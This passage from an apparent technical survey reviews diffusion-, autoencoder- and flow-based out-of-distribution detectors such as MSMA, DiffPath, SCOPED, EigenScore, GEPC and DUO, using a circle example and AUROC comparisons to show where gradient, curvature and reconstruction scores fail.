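*Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023) reaches the same link by starting from the squared distance to the manifold. The gradient of half this squared distance equals x minus its projection onto the manifold, so a denoising step approximates a step of gradient descent on the squared distance.

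The approximation has known errors. Hartwig, Sassen and colleagues (2025), in *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds*, note that the ideal denoiser is an exact projection when the manifold is flat. On a curved manifold, it moves even points already on the manifold, by an amount of order σ² in the interior and σ near an edge. A real network adds its own errors, but *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that the part of the gradient that encodes the projection grows without limit as the noise vanishes, so it outweighs a learning error that grows more slowly. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) describes how, at large noise, the gradient reflects only a coarse, piecewise flat version of the manifold.

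All this favours a small noise level σ, but a small σ also keeps the noisy training points close to the manifold, so the network is not trained on the distant inputs that a detector most needs to score. Hartwig and colleagues therefore expect a reliable projection from far away only when σ is large enough.

### The circle and its centre

The circle example shows where slope and curvature each fail. For data spread evenly on the unit circle, the ideal denoiser moves a point along its radius, from distance r from the centre to distance I₁(r/σ²)/I₀(r/σ²), where I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions. The table gives exact values at A on the circle, B at its centre and C outside it.

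| Quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance to the circle | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| σ² × gradient length, σ = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.32 |
| σ² × gradient length, σ = 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Laplacian of the log-density, σ = 0.2 | −25 | +575 | −31 |
| Total variance of the clean point given x, σ = 0.2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.03 |

At σ = 0.2, the gradient gives nearly the right distance for A and C. The result is about 0.02 too large because the clean points that could have produced x lie along an arc, and their average is slightly inside the circle. Halving σ cuts the error at A to 0.005, as expected for an error of order σ².

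At B, the centre of the circle, the estimate is 0 when the true distance is 1, because equal contributions from opposite points on the circle cancel. The score therefore ranks the farthest of the three points as the most normal. With B and C as the OOD inputs, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than distance from the average. Reducing the noise does not help, because B has no unique nearest point and so the theorem does not apply. The failure is limited to a small region around the centre, and a point only 0.1 away already gets an estimate of 0.67.

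Curvature detects B. The Laplacian is the sum of the second derivatives of the log-density, positive at the bottom of a pit and negative on top of a ridge. We can find its value from a second formula given by Shoushtari and colleagues, for the covariance of the clean point given the noisy one:

Cov[u | x] = σ² (I + σ² ∇² log p_σ(x)).

Taking the trace of both sides turns the covariance into a total variance and the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, into the Laplacian. At B, the centre, the clean point could be anywhere on the circle, so the total variance is 1. Solving 1 = 0.04 × (2 + 0.04 × Laplacian) gives a Laplacian of +575. At A, the total variance is 0.04 and the Laplacian is −25. Curvature fails to identify C, outside the circle, as novel because the total variance there is slightly lower than at A. A detector that treated high variance as novel would therefore flag B but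 accept C.

### Gradient lengths at several noise levels

MSMA, introduced by Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020) in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, was the first detector built explicitly on denoising score matching. They illustrated the need for several noise levels with a one-dimensional density that has normal data around 10, a sparse region around 30 and a small separate bump around 50. The slope at the top of the bump is zero, although few data points lie there. Noise of standard deviation 10 still leaves the log-density almost flat at the bump, and a clear slope towards the normal data appears only at 20. But that much noise also blurs the normal data together with nearby outliers, so no single noise level suits every outlier.

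MSMA therefore computes the gradient length at ten noise levels, multiplies each length by the σ of its noise level, and fits a second model to the resulting ten-number lists for the training data. The second model can be a mixture of Gaussians, a flow or a nearest-neighbour search. An input is novel if its list is unusual, whether the lengths are too large or too small.

This can help detect B, the point at the centre of the circle. At σ = 1, the scaled gradient is still zero at B, but it now has length 0.55 at every training point. The second model can therefore learn that zero is abnormal, whereas a detector that treats short gradients as normal would miss B.

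When the network was trained on FashionMNIST's images of clothes, gradient lengths at the lowest noise level separated clothes from CIFAR-10 photographs but were about the same for handwritten digits as for clothes. Combining all ten noise levels separated the digits too. When the training data was SVHN, the AUROC was 1 against resized photographs from Tiny ImageNet and from LSUN, a collection of scenes. These are far-OOD tests, and resizing may have left traces that made them even easier.

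A related detector, ScoreAD, uses the gradient's direction instead of its length. *Utilizing the Score of Data Distribution for Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to images in which each pixel records hundreds of wavelengths. The detector adds noise to a pixel's spectrum many times and measures how closely the directions of the resulting gradients agree. The gradients nearly all point the same way around an anomaly, whereas they point back to the manifold from different sides around a normal spectrum. The test would also fail at the centre of the circle, because the gradients around it point outwards in every direction and so disagree much as they do around normal data.

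### DiffPath: the route from image to noise

MSMA needs a new network for each set of normal data. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, asked whether one diffusion model could work for all of them. Their detector, DiffPath, uses a diffusion model to turn an image into noise along a deterministic path, where the predicted noise gives the direction of each step. It measures how fast the image moves along the path and how quickly that motion changes, estimating the change from the difference between successive steps.

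Heng and colleagues motivate this with a theorem that the KL divergence between two distributions equals a weighted sum of the squared differences between their gradients along the path, provided both end as the same noise. Different distributions must therefore have different gradients somewhere along the path. But the theorem does not imply that novel inputs have longer gradients, or even that the lengths differ. Since novel inputs could have longer or shorter gradients, DiffPath fits a density to the measurements from ID data, as MSMA does.

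The other gap appears when the sign of every pixel value is reversed, which produces a mirror-image path with the same lengths. A version of DiffPath that keeps only one length had an AUROC of 0.500 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from their negatives. The full version sums the first, second and third powers of both measurements. The resulting six numbers preserve the sign, and the AUROC rose to 0.994.

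DiffPath needs ten network evaluations per image, which must run one after another. Its average AUROC over twelve pairs of datasets was 0.931 with a model trained on CelebA faces, 0.850 with a model trained on ImageNet, and 0.501 with an untrained network. On the near-OOD pair of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the CelebA model's AUROC was only 0.590. As mentioned earlier, DiffPath's result on one pair depended on how its developers resized the images.

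When CIFAR-10 is the normal data and CelebA the novel data, the detector works well only with the model trained on CelebA. The AUROC is 0.897 with that model, but 0.502 with the ImageNet model and 0.484 with one trained on CIFAR-10. Although the second stage of the detector uses only ID data, the 0.897 hardly counts as detecting something unfamiliar, because the network has already learned from the novel dataset.

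In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) extend the list of measurements to identify what kind of shift has occurred. Their method, DISC, records several statistics, such as structural and perceptual similarity, at each stage of denoising. They found that standard detectors for CIFAR-10 separate normal images from novel ones well but give overlapping scores to different kinds of novel image. They also prove that for almost any single-number statistic, there are different novel distributions that the statistic cannot distinguish. However, the same construction applies to a list of numbers if different images can have the same list, so the case for DISC is mainly empirical.

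### SCOPED: slope divided by curvature

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, combine slope and curvature in one ratio. They start from an identity that holds for samples from a smooth density p:

E ‖∇ log p(x)‖² = E [−Δ log p(x)],

where Δ is the Laplacian, the trace of the Hessian. The reason is that the Hessian of log p equals ∇²p/p minus the outer product of the gradient with itself. Averaging ∇²p/p over samples from p gives the integral of ∇²p, which is zero for a density that vanishes smoothly at infinity. Taking the trace of what remains gives the identity, and it suggests the ratio

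T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / (−Δ log p(x)).

For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in d dimensions, T(x) = ‖x‖²/(dσ²). In high dimensions, T(x) is close to 1 for almost every sample, so SCOPED amounts to a typicality test. Like the earlier typicality test, it accepts the vector (1, 1, …, 1).

The ratio also need not be near 1 at every normal point, even though the averages are equal. On the circle with σ = 0.2, it is 0.01 at A, 2.0 at C and 0 at B, the centre. The extreme curvature at B would identify it as out-of-distribution, but the gradient in the numerator is zero there, so the ratio is 0 however large the curvature is.

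Barkley and colleagues found that raw values of T are not comparable across datasets and models, so they fit a smooth density to the values from ID data and treat improbable values as novel. They do this at a low and a moderate noise level and keep the larger novelty score. This calibration probably matters more than the identity in most of their image tests, because the identity concerns samples from the model's own distribution, whereas they score CIFAR-10 and SVHN with a model trained on faces.

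SCOPED's main advantage is that it needs little computation. Computing the full Hessian H would be very slow, so SCOPED estimates its trace from a single random vector v. This works because vᵀHv averages to the trace of H when the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate takes one Jacobian-vector product, which requires about as much computation as another network evaluation. Two noise levels therefore need the equivalent of four evaluations, which can run in parallel.

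The average AUROC over nine dataset pairs was 0.892, but for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 it was 0.477, slightly worse than chance. Choosing the best noise level for each pair would have raised these figures to 0.944 and 0.768. The information needed to separate the datasets better is apparently present, but finding the right noise level requires examples of the novel data.

Barkley and colleagues also tested SCOPED on pairs of datasets from one suite of simulated control tasks, such as a humanoid standing and a humanoid walking, and it separated every pair. In a second suite, training on the most varied data gave worse detectors for two of the three robots. A later section covers similar statistics computed on pretrained features.

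### EigenScore: the spread of possible clean images

EigenScore measures the uncertainty in the denoiser's estimate of the clean image. The covariance formula above can also be written as σ² times the Jacobian of the denoiser, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input. One can therefore find the directions of greatest uncertainty by slightly changing the noisy image and measuring how much the output changes. EigenScore repeats this to find the few largest eigenvalues of the covariance, standardises their sum at each noise level using the training data, and adds up the results.

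The method keeps only the largest eigenvalues because heavy noise pushes all eigenvalues towards σ², regardless of the image. In an ablation, the average AUROC was 0.834 with the top three eigenvalues and 0.652 with the mean squared denoising error.

Shoushtari and colleagues argue that the sign of this signal is reliable, unlike that of gradient length. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they found that gradient lengths were lower on the novel images. They argue that a denoiser trained on normal data must have a higher expected error on novel data. Their proposition supports only the claim that this denoiser does worse on novel data than the ideal denoiser for novel data would. The denoiser could still do better on novel data than on normal data, since simple novel images may be easier to denoise. The low variance at C in the circle example also shows that the spread can shrink outside the data.

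The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. With a diffusion model trained on each normal dataset, EigenScore averaged an AUROC of 0.869 over twelve dataset pairs, compared with 0.817 for the next-best method. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it scored 0.884, while the other diffusion detectors tested scored 0.55 to 0.62. EigenScore's AUROC fell to 0.652 when the two datasets were swapped.

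The headline figures also come from settings tuned on a validation set. With fixed settings, the result for CIFAR-100 against CelebA drops from 0.700 to 0.448, although the result for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 barely changes. The fixed settings use five noise levels, twenty noise draws and three eigenvalues. They require at least 600 network evaluations per image, because each nudge is applied in two opposite directions. Using five draws or a single eigenvalue works about as well.

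Results for the same detector can differ greatly between papers. With a CelebA model, DiffPath's AUROC for SVHN against CelebA is 0.979 in Heng and colleagues' tests but 0.328 in Shoushtari and colleagues' tests.

### GEPC: consistency under symmetries

If flipping an image leaves it equally likely under the training distribution, then flipping the image should simply flip its log-density gradient. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, use violations of this rule as a novelty score. They add noise to an image, transform it by a flip, a rotation or a one-pixel shift, compute the gradient, undo the transformation, and compare the result with the gradient of the untransformed image:

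R(x) = average over g of ‖g⁻¹ ∇ log p(gx) − ∇ log p(x)‖².

GEPC divides this quantity by the squared gradient length, so that the score measures inconsistency rather than gradient size, and then calibrates the score on in-distribution data. GEPC needs eight network evaluations per noise level, or sixteen in the reported tests.

Rouzoumka and colleagues motivate the method with a Gaussian whose mean μ moves away from the origin. The average squared length of its own gradient stays the same, while the inconsistency under a change of sign grows with ‖μ‖². But a detector has only the gradient of the training distribution, not that of the shifted one. If the training distribution is a Gaussian centred on the origin, its gradient is consistent everywhere, so R is zero for every input, however far away, whereas gradient length would detect the shift. On the circle, an exact model also gives zero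 at A, B and C. GEPC therefore relies entirely on the network's errors away from the data when the training data are truly symmetric.

They also derive a lower bound on R that grows with distance from the manifold. The bound holds only if the gradient changes with distance faster than a rate L, but they also assume that it changes no faster than L. These conditions contradict each other, so the bound never applies.

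The table compares four detectors using the AUROCs that Rouzoumka and colleagues compiled for nine dataset pairs drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The fourth column gives the average AUROC over the four pairs that do not include CelebA.

| Detector | Network evaluations per image | Average, nine pairs | Average without CelebA | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMA | 10 | 0.928 | 0.882 | 0.615 |
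| DiffPath | 10 | 0.918 | 0.848 | 0.590 |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.908 | 0.793 | 0.554 |
| SCOPED | 2, plus 2 Jacobian-vector products | 0.892 | 0.805 | 0.477 |

GEPC scores at least 0.999 on all five pairs that include CelebA, the face dataset its network was trained on, and at most 0.897 on the others. Rouzoumka and colleagues also used a network trained on LSUN scenes to find ships in radar images of the sea. The inconsistencies were concentrated on the ships and their wakes.

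MSMA, the oldest method, has the highest average, though the comparison may favour it. Rouzoumka and colleagues list it among the detectors that share a single CelebA model, but the figures they give for it match those of Heng and colleagues, who say that MSMA needs a separate model for each normal dataset. The section on reconstruction covers DUO, a newer detector tested against several of these methods.

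## Scoring by reconstruction and projection onto the data

Near the data, the step from an input to its denoised version approximates the distance to the data manifold. Reconstruction detectors also measure how far a network moves an input, but they need no density. They pass the input x through a network f that has learned to reproduce normal data, and use the size of the change as the novelty score:

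s(x) = ‖x − f(x)‖².

If f mapped every input to the nearest point on the manifold, s(x) would be the squared distance from x to the manifold. The training loss of the autoencoder, the oldest network of this kind, does not require f to do this.

### The autoencoder and its bottleneck

An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which compresses an input into a short list of numbers called its code, and a decoder D, which rebuilds the input from the code. The layer that holds the code is the bottleneck. Training minimises the average squared error over the N training examples:

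L = (1/N) Σ ‖xₙ − D(E(xₙ))‖².

A short code is meant to have room only for the ways in which normal inputs vary, so that an unfamiliar input loses detail and its reconstruction differs from the original. But the training loss has no term for unfamiliar inputs. A network that copies everything has a loss of zero and gives every input a score of zero. Only the bottleneck prevents this, and the network can still copy some unfamiliar inputs through it.

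In the circle example, the simplest autoencoder is linear and has a code of one number. It projects the plane onto a line through the centre of the circle, and every such line fits the training data equally well, with an average squared error of 0.5. The centre, B, lies on all of these lines, so its error is 0, lower than that of all but two training points. A code of two numbers is no better, because the network can then reproduce every point in the plane.

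Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, found the same problem in images. They trained each autoencoder on a single handwritten digit and tested it on the others. When zeros were the normal data and the code had 16 numbers, some other digits had a lower reconstruction error than at least 48% of the test zeros. Their explanation is that the decoder can produce a surface of images, and the training images occupy only part of it. If an unfamiliar image is close to an unused part of the surface, the autoencoder reproduces it almost unchanged.

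A longer code lets the decoder produce more images. With twos as the normal data, the AUROC fell from 0.900 with a code of four numbers to 0.652 with the longest code, which was about as long as the image. But if the code is too short, the network reconstructs even normal images badly, as Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*. Denouden and colleagues found that the best length ranged from 2 to 16 numbers depending on the digit, but they identified it from test results, which a user without OOD examples could not do.

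They fix this by adding a second term to the score, the Mahalanobis distance between the input's code and the average training code. This distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between the numbers in the code. Adding it raised the AUROC from 0.696 to 0.937 with twos and a 64-number code, but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.802 with fives and a two-number code. Distance from an average also has the weakness seen on the circle. If the training codes form a ring, the empty middle gets the lowest score.

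On photographs, autoencoders have the same bias as likelihood. Graham and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.032 against SVHN, which means it almost always reconstructed the house numbers better than the CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC only to 0.045. When they trained on SVHN and used CIFAR-10 as the novel data, the plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.994.

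### Noise and masks as bottlenecks

A diffusion model can reconstruct an image by adding noise to it and then removing the noise. The noise acts as the bottleneck because the amount added determines how much of the image survives. A little noise preserves almost all of the image, while the maximum preserves none of it, so the model generates a new one. One trained model can therefore provide bottlenecks of every size if the amount of noise is varied.

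Graham and colleagues built a detector, DDPM-OOD, on this idea. It reconstructs each image from 100 noise levels and compares every reconstruction with the original using mean squared error over pixels and LPIPS. LPIPS measures the distance between the two images' features in a separate image network, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than mean squared error does. DDPM-OOD standardises each of the 200 results using ID validation images, then averages them.

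DDPM-OOD reached an AUROC of 0.979 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A simpler version that used one intermediate noise level and only the squared error scored 0.378, so the high score depends on the range of noise levels, the feature comparison or both. DDPM-OOD had the best average rank of nine methods over 15 tests, but it scored only 0.685 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where the plain autoencoder reached 0.753, and 0.632 for CIFAR-10 against the same images upside down. It needed 5,050 network evaluations per image, even with a fast sampler.

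Deleting part of the image is an alternative to adding noise. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces LMD, short for "Lift, Map, Detect". LMD divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid, hides alternate squares as on a chessboard, and has the diffusion model fill them in. The model starts from pure noise and denoises the whole image step by step. After each step, LMD overwrites the visible squares with a suitably noisy copy of the original, so that the filled-in squares have to fit their surroundings. It repeats this ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time so that no telltale part of the image stays visible throughout, and takes the median LPIPS distance as the score.

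LMD relies on the hypothesis that a model fills gaps more accurately in normal images than in novel ones. A test with a model trained on human faces supported this. LMD distinguished faces from the varied photographs of ImageNet with an AUROC of 0.991, on 100 images from each set. The hypothesis did not hold for animal faces. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, used LMD with a face model to detect them and got an AUROC of 0.485, slightly worse than chance.

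### Rounding errors in a flow

A normalizing flow is invertible, so running it forwards and then backwards should return every input exactly and give every input a score of zero. In practice, computers round numbers, and the error is not zero. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, use this error as a novelty score. They start from a known bound:

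‖x − f⁻¹(f(x))‖ ≤ Lip(f⁻¹) ‖δ_z‖ + ‖δ_x‖.

Here δ_z and δ_x are the rounding errors in the two directions, and Lip(f⁻¹) is the largest factor by which the inverse stretches distances near the input. Osada and colleagues argue that the density changes abruptly beside the data manifold, which requires strong stretching there. They expect improbable latent vectors to cause larger rounding errors far from the manifold. Since the inequality gives only an upper limit, these arguments show that the error can be large for novel inputs but don't guarantee it.

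To increase the error for novel inputs, they shift the latent vector z before inverting it. The shift moves z towards √d, the typical length in d dimensions, by

λ ((‖z‖ − √d) / √d)².

For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4 and λ is 50. A vector of length 56 moves by 0.005, while one of length 63.9 moves by about 1.2, so its reconstructed image changes more.

On eleven test sets for CIFAR-10, this penalised reconstruction error averaged an AUROC of 0.963, compared with 0.949 without the penalty and 0.662 for an autoencoder. On TinyImageNet, the penalty raised the average much more, from 0.799 to 0.974. Some of the test sets contained adversarial examples, which are normal images with small changes designed to fool a classifier. One kind left the length of the latent vector almost unchanged, so a typicality test on length scored only 0.511, while the penalised error scored 0.950. Osada and colleagues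 chose λ empirically, and their tests did not include SVHN, the dataset on which likelihood performs worst.

In *Out-of-distribution detection using normalizing flows on the data manifold*, Razavi, Mehmanchi and colleagues (2023) give a flow a real bottleneck by training it so that the first few latent coordinates suffice to reconstruct normal data. Their score adds the reconstruction error to the negative log-likelihood. They illustrate why they combine the two with data spread unevenly along a semicircle. Reconstruction error alone gives nearly the same score to points in dense and sparse stretches, while likelihood along the curve ignores how far a point lies from it.

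### Training a projection

Dehaene, Frigo and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Energy-Based Projection on a Normal Data Manifold for Anomaly Localization*, note that an autoencoder's behaviour away from normal data comes with no guarantee, although that is where a detector uses it. One scratch on a product can spoil the reconstruction of the entire photograph. They therefore keep the trained autoencoder but change the input x₀ by gradient descent, looking for an image x that minimises

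L_r(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖₁,

where L_r is the autoencoder's reconstruction loss. The last term adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. It stands in for the number of changed pixels, which has no useful gradient. The result approximates the smallest perturbation back to the data, and the changed pixels mark the defect. On photographs of carpet, this raised the AUROC for classifying individual pixels as defective or normal from 0.539 to 0.734. But the loss L_r still defines what counts as normal, so a defect that the autoencoder copies well gives the descent little reason to change anything.

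Bauer (2026), in *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection*, trains the network itself to act as a projection. The starting point is a condition on f, where 𝓜 is the set of normal data:

f(x) = x if and only if x ∈ 𝓜.

This condition requires a model to return normal inputs unchanged and to change all others. Training a plain autoencoder encourages only the first, but detection depends on the second. The condition also treats rare and common normal inputs alike. Razavi and colleagues' combined score penalises rarity, whereas Bauer wants to avoid flagging inputs that are merely rare.

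To teach the network to change abnormal inputs, Bauer damages normal images during training. A smooth random mask m, with values from 0 to 1, selects regions of a normal image x, and a texture y from an unrelated dataset replaces them or shows through them:

x̂ = m ⊙ y + (1 − m) ⊙ x,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The network receives x̂ and has to recover x. Its loss is

L = (1 − λ)/‖1 − m‖₁ · ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (f(x̂) − x)‖² + λ/‖m‖₁ · ‖m ⊙ (f(x̂) − x)‖².

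The term weighted by 1 − λ penalises changes to undamaged pixels, and the term weighted by λ penalises errors in the repair. Dividing each term by the size of its region prevents large regions from dominating. Copying the input would leave the damage in place, so it no longer gives a loss of zero, and the network therefore needs no bottleneck.

The target of this training is what Bauer calls the conservative projection:

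Π(x) = argmin over y ∈ 𝓜 of ‖x − y‖₀,

where ‖x − y‖₀ is the number of pixels that differ. The nearest image by straight-line distance might differ slightly from x at every pixel. The conservative projection changes as few pixels as possible, by any amount, so it repairs a scratch and leaves the rest of the photograph alone.

Bauer proves a theorem about the network that minimises the expected squared error, given enough capacity. Suppose each damaged image divides in only one way into normal pixels N and abnormal pixels A. Then the best possible network satisfies

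f_N(x̂) = x̂_N and f_A(x̂) = E[x_A | x_N = x̂_N].

The reconstruction with the lowest expected squared error keeps the normal pixels, which are already known, and replaces the abnormal ones with the average of everything that could have been there. When several repairs are possible, their average may not be a normal image and typically looks blurred.

In the circle example, the coordinates correspond to pixels. Suppose training replaces one randomly chosen coordinate with an unrelated value. At C = (1.3, 0), the first coordinate must be damaged, since no point on the circle has a coordinate of 1.3. Its original value was equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the best output is the average, (0, 0). This output is not on the circle, but it is 1.3 away from C, so the detector flags C. At the centre, B = (0, 0), either coordinate could be damaged. The possible originals are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1)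 and (0, −1), and their average is (0, 0), so the network returns B unchanged and the detector accepts it. The assumption of a unique correction fails at B. Bauer acknowledges that this assumption does not always hold for images but expects the ambiguity to be small.

Bauer also proposes applying the network repeatedly to sharpen blurred repairs. This converges to a normal image if each pass reduces the remaining distance to the data by at least a fixed proportion and leaves the undamaged pixels unchanged. For data on the circle, no continuous network can shrink the distance this way for every input and also leave the circle fixed. Dividing such a network's output by its length would give a continuous map from the disc to its rim that keeps the rim in place, and no such map exists. Repeated application could therefore work near the data but not everywhere.

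The method also assumes that a network trained on artificial damage will generalise to real defects, since the theorem covers only inputs like those in training. Bauer argues that it will, because an opaque patch contains no information about what it hides. The most stable solution is then to ignore the patch and fill the gap from its surroundings, which works whatever the patch looks like. But the network must still recognise which pixels to ignore. For the repairs to converge, the damage must also move the image mostly away from the manifold, since a change along the manifold produces another normal image. Bauer supports this step with an informal argument and describes the proofs as preliminary.

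Bauer trained a separate network for each of the 27 product categories in two photograph collections, MVTec AD and VisA. The AUROC for telling defective products from sound ones was 0.999 on MVTec AD and 0.985 on VisA, compared with 0.630 and 0.549 for a standard autoencoder. The best competing methods did equally well, so the result supports the training objective more than it advances the state of the art. For locating defects on VisA, the average precision over pixels was 0.538, compared with 0.476 for the next-best method. On overlap with each defective region, Bauer's method scored only 0.822, compared with 0.971 for the best method. Bauer considers this measure less trustworthy because it rewards marking too much of the image. Many of the competitors' figures come from earlier publications, and for some VisA categories Bauer's networks received images with the background already removed.

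The method cannot reliably find what Bauer calls logical anomalies, such as a box with the wrong number of parts, where every region looks normal by itself. The theory also applies poorly to wholly novel images, because it assumes that some pixels are normal and can guide the repair. An image of a house number given to a network trained on animals and vehicles may have no such pixels.

### When reconstruction ranks inputs backwards

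Javid and colleagues explain why a diffusion model can reconstruct novel images better than normal ones, even if it is a perfect denoiser for its training data. Let p be the normal data and q the novel data, and let D_p and D_q be the ideal denoisers for each. The detector uses D_p for every input. At a given noise level, the average error on novel data minus the average error on normal data is

gap = (e_q − e_p) + E_q ‖D_p − D_q‖²,

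where e_q is the error of D_q on its own data and e_p is the error of D_p on its own data. The formula holds because the error of D_p on novel data equals the unavoidable error e_q plus the squared difference between the two denoisers. The difference term is a mismatch penalty and cannot be negative. The term e_q − e_p compares how hard the two kinds of data are to denoise and can have either sign. If novel images are much easier to denoise, the gap is negative and the score ranks the two groups backwards on average.

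To test this, Javid and colleagues trained denoisers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and measured both terms. SVHN's house-number images were so much easier to denoise that the mismatch penalty offset only 18% to 51% of their advantage. With squared error alone as the score, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.148 for CIFAR-10 and 0.122 for CIFAR-100.

At the highest noise levels, the denoiser returns the average of the training data whatever the input, so the score becomes the squared distance from that average. SVHN images have a similar average but vary less around it, which is enough to give them lower scores than in-distribution images. This smaller variation also gave SVHN a high likelihood.

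Novel data can also score too low when they lie between groups of normal data. Javid and colleagues prove this for normal data on two parallel sheets a distance ω apart and novel data on the plane halfway between them, with the same spread along it. If the noise is large compared with ω, a noisy input could have come from either sheet, so the ideal denoiser averages the two possibilities and returns a point near the middle plane. That point is nearly right for novel inputs and wrong for normal ones. They prove that novel inputs have a lower average error than normal ones when the noise is large enough, and a higher one when it is small enough.

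The denoiser's uncertainty is still informative in this example. Near the middle plane, the clean point could be on either sheet, so its variance given the noisy input is large. Javid and colleagues prove that the total variance is higher on average for novel inputs at every noise level between zero and the maximum.

The centre of the circle, B, is like the middle plane in that it has normal data on opposite sides. The table gives exact averages over the added noise for the ideal denoiser. These values differ from those in the earlier table, where no noise was added to the test points.

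| Average over the added noise | A (on the circle) | B (centre) | C (outside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, σ = 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Reconstruction error, σ = 1 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Total variance, σ = 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Total variance, σ = 1 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

At σ = 0.2, reconstruction error ranks both novel points, B and C, above A. Gradient length failed at B because the pulls from opposite sides cancelled, but here the added noise moves B off the centre, and the denoiser sends it to one side of the circle. At σ = 1, the denoiser returns points near the centre, so B has a lower error than the training data. Variance ranks B correctly at both noise levels but misses C, which reconstruction error detects, so combining the two could flag both points.

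### DUO's second signal

DUO combines reconstruction error with a measure related to this variance. EigenScore estimates the variance from how the denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input, while DUO measures how an inner layer responds.

A layer's reactions to changes in its input can contain information that its activations do not. For example, suppose a feature equals x for normal inputs between 0 and 1, and 2(x − 2) for novel inputs between 2 and 2.5. If the inputs are evenly spread, the feature is evenly spread between 0 and 1 in both cases, so its value cannot distinguish normal inputs from novel ones. Its slope separates them perfectly because it is 1 for normal inputs and 2 for novel ones.

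To compute the signal, DUO adds noise to the image and then nudges the noisy image by ±0.1 along each of 32 random directions v_j. For each direction it records the change in the inner features φ:

r_j = [φ(x + 0.1v_j) − φ(x − 0.1v_j)] / 0.2.

The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of the average of r_j r_jᵀ. It is high when the features react strongly along a few directions.

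The case for using an inner layer is that later layers may weaken the signal. In the two-sheet example, Javid and colleagues construct an almost optimal denoiser whose inner features react more to novel inputs than to normal ones, but whose output does the opposite. This proves that the signal can disappear, but the evidence that it does so in trained networks is experimental. With SVHN as the novel data, the best inner layers reacted more to novel images than to normal ones, while the output reacted about equally to both or more to the normal ones.

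DUO chooses its settings without OOD data. It rotates and flips ID images and selects the layer whose sensitivity best separates them from the originals. It then keeps the three noise levels at which sensitivity varies least across ID images, relative to its average. The final score is

S(x) = γ z_R(x) + (1 − γ) z_J(x),

where z_R is the reconstruction error and z_J the sensitivity, both standardised on ID images. The weight γ also comes from the rotated and flipped images and ranges from 0.21 for CIFAR-10 to 0.51 for CelebA. This procedure assumes that a layer which reacts to an upside-down photograph will also react to an unfamiliar one.

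Over twelve dataset pairs, the average AUROC was 0.704 for reconstruction alone, 0.856 for sensitivity alone and 0.897 for DUO. Most of the performance therefore comes from sensitivity, but adding reconstruction helps considerably when SVHN is the normal data. With CIFAR-10 as the novel data, it raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.995.

### Twelve dataset pairs

Javid and colleagues compared DUO with other detectors on every pairing of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, using 500 normal and 500 novel images per pair. The table shows the average AUROC, the AUROC for three of the pairs (normal data named first), and the time per image on an Nvidia A100 processor.

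| Detector | Main signal | Average, 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / CelebA | Network evaluations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | Likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.484 | – | – |
| Typicality test | Likelihood | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.464 | – | – |
| SCOPED | Slope and curvature | 0.756 | 0.658 | 0.553 | 0.821 | – | – |
| GEPC | Gradient consistency | 0.784 | 0.750 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 16 | 0.15 |
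| DiffPath | Gradient path | 0.784 | 0.729 | 0.554 | 0.887 | 10 | 0.29 |
| EigenScore | Output uncertainty | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.427 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| LMD | Reconstruction | 0.771 | 0.821 | 0.601 | 0.595 | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| DDPM-OOD | Reconstruction | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.496 | 350 | 3.62 |
| DUO | Reconstruction and sensitivity | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.544 | 197 | 0.28 |

DDPM-OOD scored 0.944 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where squared error alone scored 0.148. The theory of reversal applies to squared error after a single denoising step, so reconstruction scores that compare features or denoise in several steps may still work. They can also fail, as DDPM-OOD did when it scored 0.208 against SVHN with ImageNet as the normal data.

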